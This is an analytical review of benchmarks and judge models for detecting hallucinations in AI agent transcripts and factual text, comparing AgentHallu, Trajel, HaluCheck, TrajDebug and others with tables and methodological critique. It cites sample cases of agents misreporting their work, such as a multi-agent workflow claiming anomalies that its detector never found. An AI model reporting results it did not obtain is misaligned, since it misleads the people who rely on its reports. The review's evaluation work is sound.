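Thirteen models received each question with the full transcript and had to give a verdict, a root step and an explanation. GPT-5 had the best F1 on whole runs, 70.2 out of 100, compared with 48.5 for guessing. This F1 is the mean of the scores for "hallucinated" and "sound", so a judge that flagged every run would get 39. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best step accuracy, naming the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for guessing. The eight open models averaged 45.8 on whole runs and 10.9% on steps, about the same as guessing.

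The miss and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and balanced accuracy. The last column assumes that a judge does not name a step in any run it passes.

| Judge | F1, whole runs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Step accuracy | Step accuracy in hallucinated runs it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 36% | 17% | 32.7% | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 39% | 26% | 35.0% | 58% |
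| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 64.6 | 19% | 52% | 41.1% | 51% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.3 | 26% | 43% | 36.3% | 49% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 63.6 | 28% | 45% | 33.4% | 46% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro identifies the hallucinated step more often than GPT-5, apparently because it flags more runs. When either model flags a hallucinated run, it identifies the right step about half the time. But Gemini also flags about half of the runs without hallucinations, which would make it a poor choice for stopping agents automatically.

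Showing the judge the transcript one step at a time, and stopping at the first step it flags, raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, above Gemini's 41.1% with the whole transcript. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 19.0% to 35.9%. GPT-5 used more than three times as many tokens with this method, and its F1 on whole runs fell slightly, to 68.5.

#### The tool-use figure

Liu, Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that Gemini-2.5-Pro's step accuracy drops to 11.6% on tool-use hallucinations. In their results table, 11.6% is the average of the five proprietary models, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 14.6%.

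| Category | Average of five proprietary models | Best model | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 26.9% | GPT-5, 31.3% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 34.6% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 45.1% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 54.9% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 64.4% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 47.9% | GPT-5-mini, 61.6% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 19.4% | 7.2% |

Tool use is the hardest category by either figure. GPT-5 found the root step in 5 of the 103 runs, fewer than guessing would. Unclear labels probably don't explain this, because the annotators agreed on the root step more often in tool-use tasks (85.4%) than in any other domain. Models did badly on missing calls, unnecessary calls and wrong values (as in the flight example, where the agent searched for Berlin). Claude-4.5-Sonnet did notably better on conflicts between simultaneous calls, which may leave a visible contradiction in the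 transcript.

#### How the selection affects the scores

Before the labelling, Liu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge every run, and removed those on which all four agreed on both the verdict and the step. They also removed runs with one or two steps and runs that ended without an answer. As with FaithBench, leaving out the cases that every judge got right makes the set harder than ordinary output, by an unknown amount.

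The filter also makes the models harder to compare. It removed cases that all four filtering models got right, and those four are among the thirteen tested. Each of them lost a success with every case removed, while Claude-4.5-Sonnet lost one only when it had also got the case right. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that three models had an F1 about 18% lower on AgentHallu than on older collections such as RAGTruth. They attribute the drop to long runs and varied errors, but the filter probably caused some of it.

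Labelling runs by their final answers causes a different problem, because an agent can invent something along the way and still answer correctly. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs of web-research agents. Experts found harmful errors in 36.9% of the successful runs. If AgentHallu's 250 sound runs contain errors at a similar rate, some of the errors counted as the judges' false alarms were real. The rule also counts arithmetic mistakes as hallucinations, which is a broader definition than most collections of document answers use.

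### Industrial workflows

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) labels every kind of error in a run, including errors that leave the answer correct. Its collection, Trajel, has 225 runs on 42 tasks about simulated industrial equipment. Four specialist agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, and a fifth writes the reply. In one run, a user asks about anomalies in the water flow of Chiller 6. The anomaly detector returns nothing, but the fifth agent writes that anomalies were found.

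Human reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the runs. Nearly half of these runs had more than one type of error. In the chiller run, for example, the agent claimed a result without a completed check, and it also invented the result. The table shows how many of the human labels a judge model also assigned.

| Type | What goes wrong | Runs with this type | Share of all labels | Also found by the judge | Judge only |
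| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural | skips or invents a required step | 95 | 38.5% | 78 | 26 |
| Factual | contradicts the data | 65 | 26.3% | 50 | 24 |
| Scope | an agent acts outside its role | 49 | 19.8% | 33 | 9 |
| Logical | the conclusion doesn't follow | 21 | 8.5% | 4 | 6 |
| Referential | refers to an earlier result or entity that doesn't exist | 17 | 6.9% | 3 | 7 |

The judge did worst on logical and referential errors, which require comparing one step with others. It found only 7 of the 38 labelled errors of these types. The exact rates are uncertain with so few examples, but a whole-run score would not show this weakness, because a run counts as caught even when the judge names the wrong type of error.

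Scope errors are harder to interpret. Badave and colleagues define them by an agent's role, but the judge's instructions describe them as answering a different question or changing the target of the task, which is closer to a mistake of intent. In one example from the instructions, a user asks about Chiller 6 and the agent looks up Chiller 9.

#### Four kinds of detector on the same workflows

Badave and colleagues also trained three smaller models. BERT, an encoder, classified individual steps. An entailment model compared each step with the steps before it. Longformer, an encoder for long inputs, processed the whole transcript.

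| Detector | F1 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, single steps | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Entailment model | 0.563 | 0.689 |
| Longformer, whole transcript | 0.533 | 0.599 |
| Judge model | 0.855 | not reported |
| Flagging every run | 0.812 | 0.500 |

Comparing a step with its history gave a higher AUROC than reading the step alone, and reading everything at once gave the lowest. None of the three methods performed well, and 225 runs is very little training data.

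The three trained models' F1 scores are not comparable with those of the other two. If Longformer had been scored on all the runs, its recall of 61.5% would mean it caught about 94 of the 153 hallucinated runs. Its precision of 47.1% would then mean about 106 false alarms, but only 71 runs are sound. The other trained models' figures don't fit the full set of runs either. Badave and colleagues must have scored these models on a different mix of examples or averaged the results differently.

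The judge's F1 of 0.855 is only slightly higher than the 0.812 it would get by flagging every run. The judge missed 12 of the 153 hallucinated runs (7.8%) but flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones (50.7%), for a balanced accuracy of 70.7%. Its instructions also included the expected answer, which an operator wouldn't normally have.

The judge's agreement with people may be overstated too. Badave and colleagues describe the reviewers as blind to the judge's output, but they also say that reviewers receive a file containing the judge's evaluation, with instructions to ignore it at first. Their kappa of 0.456 measures agreement between the judge and a human reviewer, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree.

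They recommend a signal that takes less computing. The software that runs the workflows marks each finished run for qualities such as task completion and clear, justified reasoning. Reviewers found hallucinations in 94.3% of the runs without the reasoning mark and 9.1% of those with it, an AUROC of 0.908. This is much better than the trained models, but judging whether reasoning is justified is already close to judging whether it contains hallucinations. The software assigns the mark when the run ends, so it would need changes before the mark could be used to stop an agent midway.

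### Newer judges

*AgentProcessBench*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), labels each of the 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 successful and failed runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a page that turns out to be missing. After a wrong step, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

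Gemini-3-Flash with reasoning switched on did best of the 20 models, labelling 81.6% of steps correctly and handling the first error correctly in 65.8% of runs. The second figure isn't comparable to the 41.1% on AgentHallu, because Fan and colleagues included runs without any error, which a judge gets right by flagging nothing, and kept the easy runs. Even the best models labelled too many steps "correct", and they had the most trouble with neutral steps.

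Both collections take tool-calling tasks from BFCL, a public test of function calls. On these tasks, Gemini-3-Flash correctly identified the first error in 64.0% of runs, about the same as on the web and customer-service tasks. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did so in only 44.4%, its lowest score on any of the four kinds of task. So not every newer judge does poorly on tool calls, although GPT-5.2 may still have the weakness GPT-5 showed on AgentHallu.

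Errors are harder to locate in the transcripts of research agents, because these agents follow many leads that prove useless but do no harm. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 research-agent runs that contained an error and divided each into about 12 segments. When prompted directly, GPT-5.4 found the first harmful segment in 14.9% of runs overall, 21.5% in the easier group and 5.0% in the harder group.

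The paper's method lists the claims an agent makes, checks the evidence for each, and traces which later segments rely on unsupported claims. It raised GPT-5.4's F1 on harmful segments from 33.9 to 52.5, but its accuracy at locating the first error rose only to 20.8%. The best first-error accuracy with any model was 24.1%. Judges can often identify the unreliable parts of such a run without locating the first error.

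### What longer runs do to accuracy

GPT-5's step accuracy on AgentHallu was 40.3% on runs of up to five steps and 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. The average for three models fell from 29.9% to 11.4%.

Part of this fall is expected because a longer run has more steps to choose from. Picking one step at random would be right at least 20% of the time in the short runs and at most 9% in the long ones. Relative to random picking, GPT-5 did no worse on long runs, but a developer who needs the exact step is still less likely to get it there.

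Qi and colleagues tested newer models on much longer runs. They labelled 486 failed runs, 400 from τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change real software. They also used five existing datasets, including both parts of Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs by teams of agents. Qi and colleagues told the judges that every run had failed and asked them to identify the exact step at the root of the failure. The researchers' own method, TrajDebug, ran on the open model Qwen3-235B.

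| Set | Mean steps | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | TrajDebug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 8.7 | 28.6% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| GAIA (assistant questions) | 28.7 | 20.4% | 30.6% | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29.3 | 41.5% | 52.5% | 45.3% | 52.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 51.6 | 13.8% | 20.7% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
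| WebShop (online shopping) | 51.8 | 14.0% | 32.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 60.0 | 11.0% | 19.0% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 119.7 | 10.5% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 24.4% |

Accuracy is generally lower on the sets with longer runs, but length can't be the only cause. GAIA and τ²-Bench runs are equally long, yet every judge scored at least 10 percentage points higher on τ²-Bench. GPT-5.4 also scored higher on τ²-Bench than on the much shorter Who&When runs.

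Long runs also contain more mistakes that don't matter. In 50 failed runs from the older sets, annotators found 381 errors, or seven to eight per run, though each run had only one root step. The agent later repaired 62% of the other 331 errors, and another 7% were never corrected but did no harm. A judge that picks the first mistake in a run will therefore often be wrong.

TrajDebug is designed to discard such errors. It accepts an error only if it can quote both the faulty statement and whatever that statement conflicts with, and then checks whether the agent fixed the problem later. For distant steps, it reads summaries instead of the full text. When Qi and colleagues replaced the summaries with a transcript cut to fit, accuracy on τ²-Bench fell from 52.8% to 20.0%. How a long run is presented to a judge can therefore matter more than which model the judge uses.

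Better step accuracy may not help the agent much. Qi and colleagues gave an agent feedback on its failed tasks and let it try again. Its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TrajDebug's feedback and to 87.3% with feedback from a plain prompt. A second attempt without feedback might also have fixed some of the failures, but they didn't test that.

### Labels that give away the step

A rule that ignores a run's content can also find the labelled step if the labels tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested such rules on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. On three sets of failed runs by Llama agents, the rule of always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge was correct less often on all three sets.

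The last-step rule works because most of these agents gave up. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to find the step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 (11.1%) had such a step. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. On the failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

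AgentHallu probably has less of this problem, because Liu, Yang and colleagues removed runs that ended without an answer. But they compare their judges only with random guessing, which scores 8.7%, and always naming the same step might score higher. On the automatically built part of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while published methods range from 12.5% to 51.6%. The best methods clearly use the content of the run, but some score no higher than this fixed guess.

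Judging whole runs was also difficult on τ-bench, where success depends on the final state of a database and an agent can end a failed run as politely as a successful one. A Mistral-24B judge called 99% of runs failures, and the probabilities behind its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.433. Using the number of steps as the score gave 0.716. Measuring how far the agent's activations were from those in successful runs gave 0.787, and needed no labelled failures for training. However, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, only a quarter of the runs this last method flagged would be real failures if 5% of runs failed. The figures cover failures of every kind, so they apply to hallucinations only indirectly.

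Some runs may not have a single correct root step. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one labelled error in 81.1% of 143 *TRAIL* runs. The labels can also be inconsistent within a run. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes one *TRAIL* run in which the agent repeatedly calls a page-scrolling tool with malformed input. In two steps the label is on the tool call, and in the next two it is on the model output that produced the call. A judge that always chose the same location would be wrong on two of these four steps. Qiu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by planting the errors themselves.

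## Errors planted in documents and in agent transcripts

Planting errors lets researchers test the same models on very different material. Qiu and colleagues tested fourteen models on both factual text and agent transcripts. Their collection, HaluCheck, has 42,980 hallucinated examples in English and Chinese, most of them paired with a correct original. They chose planted errors because natural ones are infrequent, differ from model to model and are expensive to label.

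### How HaluCheck plants an error

Qiu and colleagues decided what to plant in factual text by looking at the errors models make on their own. In descriptions of people and other subjects, models were especially unreliable on numbers and dates, and made many mistakes about people and man-made things. HaluCheck therefore uses three kinds of error in text: a fact moved from one person, place or organisation to another, a changed number or date, and an invented detail.

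A program marks the names, dates and numbers in a Wikipedia passage and selects 10%, 25% or 60% of them. A language model then replaces those and records every change. For question-answering data, the model receives a question, the correct answer and any available evidence, and writes one correct and one hallucinated answer. These two methods produced 18,024 hallucinated texts in English and 8,922 in Chinese. Another 500 texts in each language are encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist.

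In a transcript, the model changes a single turn and then adjusts the later turns so that the run still makes sense. There are 6,743 such transcripts in English and 8,291 in Chinese, with three kinds of error:

- In a planning error, the agent bases its plan on an unsupported premise.
- In a tool-use error, it calls the wrong tool or passes an invented or unsuitable value, such as Berlin in the flight example.
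- In a perception error, it misreports or leaves out something a tool returned, while the tool's output stays as it was.

Errors in both materials come in three degrees of subtlety.

| Degree | Example in text | Example in a transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | An Israeli music duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985. | The agent clicks "YES" on a web page instead of "Next / Find Your Destination". |
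| Moderate | An actress appears in season 13 of a television show instead of season 16. | A tool returns an author's ID as 5, and the agent reports 8. |
| Subtle | A song's year changes from 1941 to 1942 and its chart run from 29 weeks to 28, and a magazine citation is invented. | An agent looking for an actor's film decides to check Australian productions first because the actor is Australian. |

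The last example is a planning error, and a reasonable reader might not call it a hallucination. After the added reasoning, the agent searches for the actor's films.

Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick planted the errors. All three models then scored every example for qualities such as validity and fluency, and examples were kept only if each score passed a threshold. Programs also checked that the planted error matched its record and that the transcript was still its original length.

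People then checked 100 examples of each type of material in each language. They judged about 98% of the planted errors in text to be valid, but only 92.2% of those in English transcripts and 84.1% of those in Chinese ones. A separate check compared the perplexity of the hallucinated texts and the originals, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. In Chinese, the two had almost the same perplexity (16.74 and 16.67). In English, perplexity was about 10% higher for the hallucinated texts (12.14 and 11.05), so editing may have left a slight trace that a trained detector could learn.

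### Half a mark for "uncertain"

The models took a smaller test, with about 2,000 examples of each material in each language, half of them sound. No hallucinated example appeared alongside its own original. A model could answer that the example contained a hallucination, that it didn't, or that it was uncertain. Accuracy gives half a mark for the third answer:

accuracy = (correct verdicts + 0.5 × "uncertain" answers) / all examples.

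A model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%, the same as guessing, so a cautious model can look weak. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" on more than half of the English texts, and its accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-5.4. But the published rates imply that when GPT-5-mini gave a verdict, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. A developer who can send doubtful cases to a person might prefer GPT-5-mini.

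Giving half marks for "uncertain" also affects recall, the share of hallucinated texts a model catches, on invented subjects. Of the 500 English texts, Gemini-3.1-Pro flagged 34 and answered "uncertain" on the other 466, so its recall was only 53.4% even though it accepted none as true. GPT-5-mini also accepted none, but it flagged 467, so its recall was 96.7%. In Chinese, both Llama models and Qwen3-30B accepted more than a fifth of the texts. None of the texts on invented subjects are sound, so a model that flagged every text would also do well on them.

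On transcripts, no model answered "uncertain" more than 2.2% of the time, so half marks make almost no difference to those scores.

### The same models on text and transcripts

Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most accurate model on factual text, at 84.9% in English and 84.4% in Chinese. On transcripts, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most accurate in Chinese, at 64.6%. The table shows the accuracy of ten of the fourteen models. "Text" here excludes the invented subjects.

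| Model | English text | English transcripts | Chinese text | Chinese transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.9% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.5% | 72.1% | 77.6% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 65.8% | 68.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.3% | 70.7% | 63.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5% | 70.6% | 59.5% | 45.6% |
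| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1% | 67.8% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 66.6% | 52.8% | 54.9% |

Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that transcripts are harder than text holds in Chinese, but not for most models in English. Thirteen of the fourteen models did worse on Chinese transcripts than on Chinese text. The two Gemini models also did worse on transcripts in English, but at least eight models did better. Qwen3-8B, which was close to guessing on English text, scored almost 13 percentage points higher on English transcripts.

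The models also differ far more on English text, where accuracy spans 31 points, than on English transcripts, where thirteen of the fourteen score between 65.8% and 72.4%. With about 2,000 transcripts, the margin of error is roughly 2 points either way, so the top three models on transcripts are effectively tied.

On Chinese transcripts, twelve models scored between 45% and 53%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Tencent's HY3-Preview both scored exactly 50.00%, the score a model would get by flagging every transcript, and neither ever answered "uncertain". Their scores for finding the planted turn, 50.10% and 51.00%, are also consistent with flagging everything. Qiu and colleagues calculate those scores only over the hallucinated transcripts that a model flags, and the two percentages correspond to 501 and 510 out of 1,000.

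### Planning errors are the hardest to catch

Averaged over the models, planning errors were harder to detect and to locate than the other two kinds.

| Kind of error | Transcripts flagged | Planted turn found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| Tool use | 82.4% | 51.4% |
| Perception | 83.9% | 51.6% |

A likely reason is that plans are harder to check. A perception error conflicts with a tool result that is usually nearby, but an agent can often plan a task in several sensible ways. Some of the planted planning errors, like the one about Australian films, may also be too mild to count.

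The order is different for the natural errors in AgentHallu, where judges had much more trouble locating tool-use errors than planning errors. The difference may come from how HaluCheck plants its tool-use errors. The transcript has to keep its original length, so the procedure can change a call but can't easily remove or add one. Missing and unnecessary calls were among the errors that judges rarely located in AgentHallu.

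Subtlety affects detection differently in transcripts and in text. In transcripts, models found the planted turn in 56.0% of obvious cases, 47.2% of moderate ones and 45.4% of subtle ones. In text, they caught 87.5% of obvious errors, 76.7% of moderate ones and 81.6% of subtle ones, and they corrected the subtle errors most successfully. Some subtle texts contain an invented detail as well as changed facts, as in the song example, which gives a model one more thing to notice. Invented details may also be easier to correct, since the instructions allow a model to delete them.

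#### Estimating the false alarms

Qiu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but when half of the transcripts are sound, it follows from accuracy and recall:

false-alarm rate = recall + 1 - 2 × accuracy.

The models' recall averages 79.9% across the three kinds of error, and their accuracy averages 59.5% over both languages. From these averages, the estimated false-alarm rate is about 0.799 + 1 - 1.189 = 0.61, or 61%. This assumes that the three kinds of error are equally common and that the published recall covers both languages. The same calculation for text gives about 52%, counting each "uncertain" answer as half a flag.

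The gap between recall and the false-alarm rate is more certain, because it depends only on accuracy. On average, models flagged hallucinated transcripts more often than sound ones, by 36 percentage points in English but only 2 in Chinese. Even GPT-5.4 had a gap of 45 points in English, so if it caught 90% of hallucinated transcripts, it would also flag about 45% of sound ones.

Recall can be misleading on its own. In a small experiment reported in *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and planted 300 single errors in correct runs. Four of the six kinds of error left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without first checking the customer's eligibility. A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B saw only the customer's request and the final reply, so it couldn't detect these errors. It still flagged 34% to 76% of each kind,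 because it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often.

When shown every step and told to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these errors and none of the 100 correct runs. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same instructions, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99% but it did not separate correct runs from faulty ones. It also performed close to chance on HaluCheck's transcripts in both languages.

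Mohammadi recommends comparing how often a judge flags each faulty run with how often it flags the correct run it came from. HaluCheck's full collection contains such pairs, although its test set splits the pairs up.

#### Finding the right turn

On HaluCheck, Gemini-3.1-Pro identified the planted turn in 76.2% of the English transcripts it correctly flagged, and GPT-5.4 did so in 73.3%. The best judges on AgentHallu did this in only about half of the hallucinated runs they flagged. The models in HaluCheck are newer, but its test may also be easier to pass by guessing.

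Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, found this problem with errors they had planted in runs from AgentBank, a collection that HaluCheck also uses. In early tests, models scored as high as about 71.5% at locating errors, but they had often guessed the right step without noticing what was wrong with it. *TrajAD* therefore also required a model's description of the error to resemble the planted error. Under this rule, none of the four untrained models it tested, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters, located more than 9.1% of the errors.

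HaluCheck counts only the turn number. Without knowing what a detector would score by always naming the same position, it's hard to say how much of the 76.2% comes from reading the transcript.

### What differs besides the material

Factual text in HaluCheck comes without a source, and the model is instructed to compare it with real-world facts. The model therefore has to know, for example, that Samsung televisions run on Tizen, not webOS. A transcript includes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results, so a model that knows little about television software can still notice that a tool returned 5 and the agent reported 8.

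This probably explains why so many weaker models did better on English transcripts. The text scores mostly measure factual correctness and depend on what a model has learned, while the transcript scores measure faithfulness to supplied material. Another result supports this explanation. When Qiu and colleagues had the models describe Chinese encyclopedia subjects, those that wrote more factually accurate descriptions were also better at locating errors in Chinese text, with a correlation of 0.83.

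HaluCheck's comparison of text with transcripts varies both the type of material and whether models have evidence to check it against. A cleaner test would give models the original Wikipedia passage along with the edited one, as RAGTruth does with its articles. The best models might then do even better on text, and weaker models might no longer appear to do better on transcripts.

HaluCheck also doesn't show how models would do on agent runs as long as the software-repair runs that Qi and colleagues studied, which average about 120 steps. Qiu and colleagues limited long transcripts to 8,192 tokens and, from one source, took only conversations of two to ten turns. They also left out simulated household tasks, because physical actions and images didn't suit a test about text.

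#### Why the Chinese transcripts are doubtful

HaluCheck's Chinese transcripts come from MSAgent-Bench, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) released with *ModelScope-Agent*, a toolkit for building agents. They produced the data by prompting gpt-3.5-turbo to write the users' instructions, the tool calls and the answers, although Qiu and colleagues call their transcripts real agent runs. Conversations in MSAgent-Bench average 1.52 turns and 1.31 steps. Such short conversations should be easy to check, so the near-50% scores are surprising.

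Invalid planted errors account for only a small part of this. If 16% of the transcripts labeled as hallucinated contained no real error, a perfect detector would mark them as error-free and still score 92% accuracy.

Some models also scored too far below chance for guessing to explain it. On 2,000 transcripts, Llama-3.3-70B scored 45.6% and Qwen3-30B 46.1%, about 4 points below chance. Both flagged sound transcripts more often than hallucinated ones. The original conversations may have contained mistakes by gpt-3.5-turbo, some of which the newer models repaired while planting an error. Flags on the originals would then count as false alarms even when they were right.

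Some evidence suggests that supposedly correct runs can contain errors. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues had a model check the AgentBank runs before editing them, it rejected 8.4%. But the people who checked HaluCheck judged 99% of the sampled Chinese transcripts valid as examples, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored well above chance, so the labels can't be mostly noise. People could settle the question by checking a sample of the "sound" transcripts that most models flagged.

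### Thinking, web search and training

Qiu and colleagues tested whether five Qwen3 models did better on text when they reasoned before answering. With this "thinking" mode on, the models detected more errors and were better at locating and correcting them. In the Samsung example, the model recalled while reasoning that webOS belongs to LG and changed its verdict. On invented subjects, thinking raised recall and made the models answer "uncertain" less often. This counted as an improvement because all of those texts were false, but the same confidence could cause false alarms on obscure subjects that do exist.

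Giving the models web search results generally helped more than thinking did. Weaker models gained the most, though they could still do worse than the best models did without search. Search results can be incomplete or irrelevant, and a weak model may not pick out the useful ones. Qiu and colleagues report these effects only for text, so their results don't show whether thinking would reduce the false alarms on transcripts. Web search probably wouldn't help much there, because the transcript already contains what the user asked for and what the tools returned.

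Training on planted errors raised scores on HaluCheck but not reliably elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 examples each of Chinese text, English text and English transcripts, half of them hallucinated. Both models improved at detecting, locating and correcting errors in the HaluCheck test set, which shared no examples with the training data. They were then tested on three outside collections:

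| Outside collection | Material | Origin of errors | Effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-Faith | Chinese answers to questions | constructed | substantial improvement |
| HaluEval | English answers to questions | planted by a language model | worse |
| AgentHallu | English transcripts | natural | worse |

The HaluEval errors were planted too, since Qiu and colleagues had a language model write new wrong answers to the HaluEval questions for this test. The drop on HaluEval therefore shows that the trained models had trouble with errors planted by a different procedure, as well as with natural ones.

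Liu, Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure the same and changed the subject instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on runs about mathematics, reasoning, programming and the web, and tested it on simulated household tasks. Its detection F1 was 83.1 out of 100, almost the same as the 83.8 for a model also trained on household tasks. It located 38.3% of the errors, compared with 52.5% for the model also trained on household tasks and 11.5% for the untrained model. The two studies suggest that a trained detector handles a new subject better than a new source of errors, but only tentatively, because they used different data and models.

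### Do planted errors predict results on natural ones?

Belikova and Rykov warn that performance on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Qiu and colleagues tested this by running the same fourteen models on 400 texts from collections of natural hallucinations and on AgentHallu. They calculated the correlation between the models' scores on HaluCheck and their scores on the natural errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

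| Measure | Chinese text | English text | English transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

For text, HaluCheck scores are a good predictor of which models will detect natural errors best. But a model with 85% accuracy on HaluCheck may have a different accuracy on natural errors, because two sets of scores can be strongly correlated even when one is consistently higher than the other.

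The results for transcripts are much weaker. Qiu and colleagues treat the correlations as support for using HaluCheck in place of natural errors, but the correlation for accuracy is only 0.17. The high correlation for recall doesn't make up for this, because some models flag more than others regardless of the input, which raises their recall on both collections without helping them tell hallucinated transcripts from sound ones.

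With fourteen models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.17 runs from about -0.40 to 0.64. Accuracy on HaluCheck's English transcripts also varies little between models, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The two collections define a hallucinated run differently too; in AgentHallu, it is a run whose final answer is wrong. A comparison would be most useful for the Chinese transcripts, but there is no natural one.

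Other studies have found that judges catch fewer natural errors than planted ones. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5-14B run the simulated support desk 60 times, and a rule-based checker found errors in 13 runs, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a solution, a pattern the planting program never produced. The sample is small, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but this shows how a planting procedure can leave out a common form of an error.

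The wording of planted errors also affects recall. One of Mohammadi's six kinds of error was an invented promise added to the agent's reply, and the program used only four different sentences for it. The step-checking judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. Different sentences could have given a recall close to 0% or close to 100%.

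*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) made a similar comparison for a system that answers questions by querying a database. The researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers. Checks that relied on a judge model held back 70% to 90% of the planted errors in their categories. But the full scoring system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the text-to-SQL model had produced itself, slightly more than the share of unedited correct answers it held back (between a third and two-fifths).

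## The same judges tested on five kinds of error

Most of the tests so far covered one or two kinds of error. Liu, Xue and colleagues gave six judges the same 9,852 items, drawn from six existing datasets and covering five kinds of error. One judge, gpt-6-sol, is an ordinary generative model. The other five are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text.

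### Models that return only a verdict

A developer sends a decision model the material to judge, a question and the permitted answers. The model scores all the permitted answers in a single pass, while a generative model writes its reply token by token (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*). For a hallucination check, the scores might be 0.83 for "hallucinated" and 0.17 for "not hallucinated".

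TypeSafe launched the first commercial model of this kind, Jev, on September 15, 2026. About a month later, Le Fil IA counted at least twenty alternatives in *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026). Liu, Xue and colleagues tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1, Cloudflare's Clef, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and Perplexity's Decider, which they call pplx. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe the Decider as an open-weight model that Perplexity made by further training Qwen3.8-27B. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data.

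The main advantage of a decision model is its price. Judging all 9,852 items cost about $0.21 with pplx and $30.80 with gpt-6-sol. pplx was also faster, averaging 0.3 seconds per verdict compared with 2.1 for gpt-6-sol. But a decision model doesn't explain its verdict, so a person reviewing a flagged answer has to find the error unaided.

### The five kinds and where they come from

The kinds follow the classification by Huang et al. The examples below are from the datasets.

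| Kind | Example | Datasets | Hallucinated / sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual contradiction | An answer says 19 EU states use the euro, and the label corrects this to 20. | FAVABench, HADTest | 344 / 1,277 |
| Fabrication | A list of great inventions includes the "chromoflare device", which doesn't exist. | FAVABench, HADTest | 339 / 1,277 |
| Conflict with context | A news summary reports four dead attackers, but the article reports three. | RAGTruth | 943 / 1,732 |
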